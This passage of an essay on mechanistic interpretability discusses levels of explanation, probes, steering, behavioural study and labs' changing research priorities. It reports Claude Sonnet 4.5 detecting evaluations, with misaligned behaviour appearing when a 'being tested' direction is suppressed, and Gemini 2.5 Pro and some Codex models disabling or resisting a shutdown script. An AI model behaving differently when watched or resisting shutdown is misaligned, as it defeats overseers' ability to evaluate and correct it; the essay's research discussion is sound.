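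Steering doesn't need a hierarchy either. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for being tested by comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. It made no difference whether the direction was a basic unit, but they did have to consider whether it also contained something related to misbehaviour that could have caused the increase by itself. If the model had still shown no misaligned behaviour, they couldn't have been sure that they had suppressed every way it could recognise a test, so a reassuring result would have needed something like completeness.

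A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Researchers can use this result to choose features for steering without deciding whether features are one level below circuits.

Probes, the classifiers that read a property from activations, also don't need a strict ordering, as long as people don't overinterpret their results. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a probe for truth that had learned from affirmative statements and failed on negated ones. Later work found that models use at least two directions for truth, one of which is sensitive to negation. The original probe could still sort statements like those in its training data, but it would be a mistake to call its direction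 *the* truth feature, because a feature for "what experts widely believe" might pass many of the same tests.

Studying behaviour depends least on an ordering of levels. In another experiment, researchers at Google DeepMind told Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve a series of maths problems in an environment that would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, though another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. This explanation refers to instructions and priorities, and the researchers didn't need to assign those to a level.

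| Practice | What it needs | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a model's true features | Uniqueness and a bottom level | Better dictionaries don't get closer to anything |
| Building up from circuits to larger structures | Stepwise composition and realisation by parts | Correct circuits leave out much of what the model does |
| Locating a function and editing it there | Realisation by a small group of parts | The edit fails when the wording or context changes |
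| Inferring that a model lacks a tendency because nobody found a feature for it | A complete list, and so stepwise composition and uniqueness | The model has the tendency anyway |
| Adding up explanations of single inputs | Uniqueness and stepwise composition | Correct explanations don't combine |
| Testing an algorithm by causal abstraction | None of the five, but limits on the alignment map | Almost any algorithm passes |
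| Probing and steering with directions | None of the five, but tests on new inputs | The direction stops working on unfamiliar text |
| Studying behaviour | None of the five, but varied conditions | The model behaves differently in untested conditions |

None of these practices needs single placement or total order, the two conditions that make levels most like the floors of a building. Researchers who say that features are "below" circuits would keep all their results if they stopped ranking everything else in the network.

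### Starting from the top

Even without a strict hierarchy, researchers have to decide what to study first. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and that scientists don't usually study such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules to predict the weather, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that single components are less informative than the organisation between them.

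They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to work with must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can only work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller.

This is a strong argument against hoping to understand a whole model at once. It is weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time, since a paragraph about how a model closes quotation marks doesn't have to cover anything else. It also applies to top-down descriptions, which leave out rare cases too.

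Their survey of failed methods is mixed evidence, because not all of the methods work up from neurons. Saliency maps, for example, don't. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, but in one study some of them barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. That is strong evidence against those maps, but not against working up from neurons. A better example is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different dataset and found that it responded most strongly to other kinds.

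Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic work needn't be reductionist, since no level of mechanism is more real than the others. They borrow the philosopher William Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up". This answers the charge of reductionism against mechanistic explanation in general, but not against the plan of finding all the features first and everything else afterwards, because that plan does give priority to the lowest level.

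"Top-down" also presupposes a top, and it isn't obvious what Hendrycks and Hiscott mean by that. A direction in one layer's activations is more abstract than a list of that layer's neurons, but it isn't larger, and it isn't closer to the model's behaviour than an attention head in the last layer. Their recommendation makes better sense as advice to prefer descriptions that predict a lot from little information, wherever researchers find them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach to studying training, looking for simple laws that govern coarse averages. They see their work as the physics of deep learning and interpretability as its biology, and expect the two to help each other.

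### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede would begin by studying what models do in varied circumstances. They take their argument from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), made a similar complaint about the study of neural circuits. One pattern of brain activity can serve several behaviours, and several patterns can serve the same behaviour. Researchers who study the activity without knowing the behaviour can easily miss what the activity is for.

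Their best example is a fish that finds its way in the dark with a weak electric field. Scientists had mapped its responses by applying signals to its whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey stimulates only a small patch of skin. When the scientists applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

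Friedman and Duede think the same problem affects attempts to find beliefs inside language models. Philosophers distinguish believing something from only accepting it as a basis for action. A belief should respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, whereas what someone accepts may vary with what is at stake. A probe for truth could succeed whether the model believes a claim or only accepts it. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to change the stakes or the evidence and see what the model does. In one study, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, for example, and then observed whether the models chose reusable utensils. Both the models' stated opinions and their choices shifted after they read about or debated such topics.

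Friedman and Duede want these experiments to be severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They concede that mechanistic work may produce important results, but they don't think it is even the largest part of the explanation. They also accept that behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in another.

Behavioural tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how serious this last limitation is. They gave a misleadingly good result because the model could tell that it was being tested, and researchers had to intervene on its activations to find that out. With Gemini and the shutdown script, by contrast, changing the prompt was enough. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* sensibly suggests that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning where there is plenty of suitable data, and is more promising where something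 stops researchers from getting the data or judging the model by its behaviour.

### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues don't think researchers should settle on a starting point. They set out principles for getting from an observation to a claim about a mechanism, and the Dallas sentence is a convenient illustration of them.

Interpretability practices begin with measurement. A feature for Texas may appear with one autoencoder but not another, and the effect of replacing an activation may depend on what researchers replace it with. The choice of autoencoder and the choice of replacement are therefore part of the evidence for any conclusion.

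Researchers should also treat their choice of what to study, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. If they find a Texas neuron, they should check whether the rest of the network still carries the information without it. Neuroscientists did this in the prefrontal cortex, where they excluded the cells that responded selectively to some aspect of a task and could still decode that aspect from the activity of the other cells. If researchers find a pattern across many neurons, they should check whether a few of those neurons are enough to carry the information.

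Finding information about Texas in the activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. Scientists can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people will categorise the object. If the Texas features matter to the answer, changing them should change what happens later in the network.

Even then, researchers know only that the features make a difference. To establish their role, researchers must say what operation the features perform and predict what should change, what should stay the same and where. For example, if the features stand for the state, replacing them with California features should change which capital the model names, but the model should still name a capital. Researchers can investigate how such roles depend on one another by disturbing several parts separately and together.

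Finally, Hu and colleagues ask what stays the same across models, tasks and training runs, and then return to the choice of object. If the Texas features differed between training runs, but the model from every run computed the state and then its capital, the two-step algorithm would be the stable explanation. Several descriptions might also capture different parts of the mechanism.

None of this needs a strict hierarchy. Hu and colleagues describe checking "adjacent levels", but a researcher only has to compare a neuron with a group that contains it, which requires only a part-whole relation. But if researchers may always revise the unit, they never have to admit that an explanation was wrong. They can avoid this by writing down their predictions before an experiment and counting a change of unit as a failure of the original hypothesis.

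### The laboratories change course

Several leading laboratories have reconsidered their goals for interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering over the previous year. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI, measures progress on concrete tasks and tries simple methods first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

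Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has given more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey first gives two practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less, and a growing number of incidents require investigating what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

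Doubts about levels seem to have played little part in either decision. Google DeepMind's team says that complete reverse engineering is far out of reach, but not that it lacks a single correct result. Still, some of the team's reasons also make strict ordering doubtful: superposition across layers, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, which prevents ablations from giving clean information. The team also suspects that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics that also matter for performance. If that is right, a list of the legible parts would be useful but incomplete, and stepwise composition would fail for any hierarchy built from them.

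Anthropic's team also plans to study models "at different levels of abstraction", which doesn't require putting those levels in a single order.

Gao defends the original ambition of full understanding, which he compares to using a proper debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. He expects that methods researchers understand will last longer as AI changes. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of success, but sees this as room for progress. One reader objected that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could invalidate the answer. This is the problem of the missing feature again, and it applies to any guarantee about a whole model.

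OpenAI calls its attempt "a very ambitious bet" and says that reading a model's written reasoning is more immediately useful. Its researchers force most weights to zero during training to try to produce networks that divide cleanly into parts. Unlike the other approaches, this one doesn't have to assume that ordinary networks already do. These models are still much smaller than the leading ones and inefficient to train, and the researchers hope either to find more efficient ways to train them or to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models.
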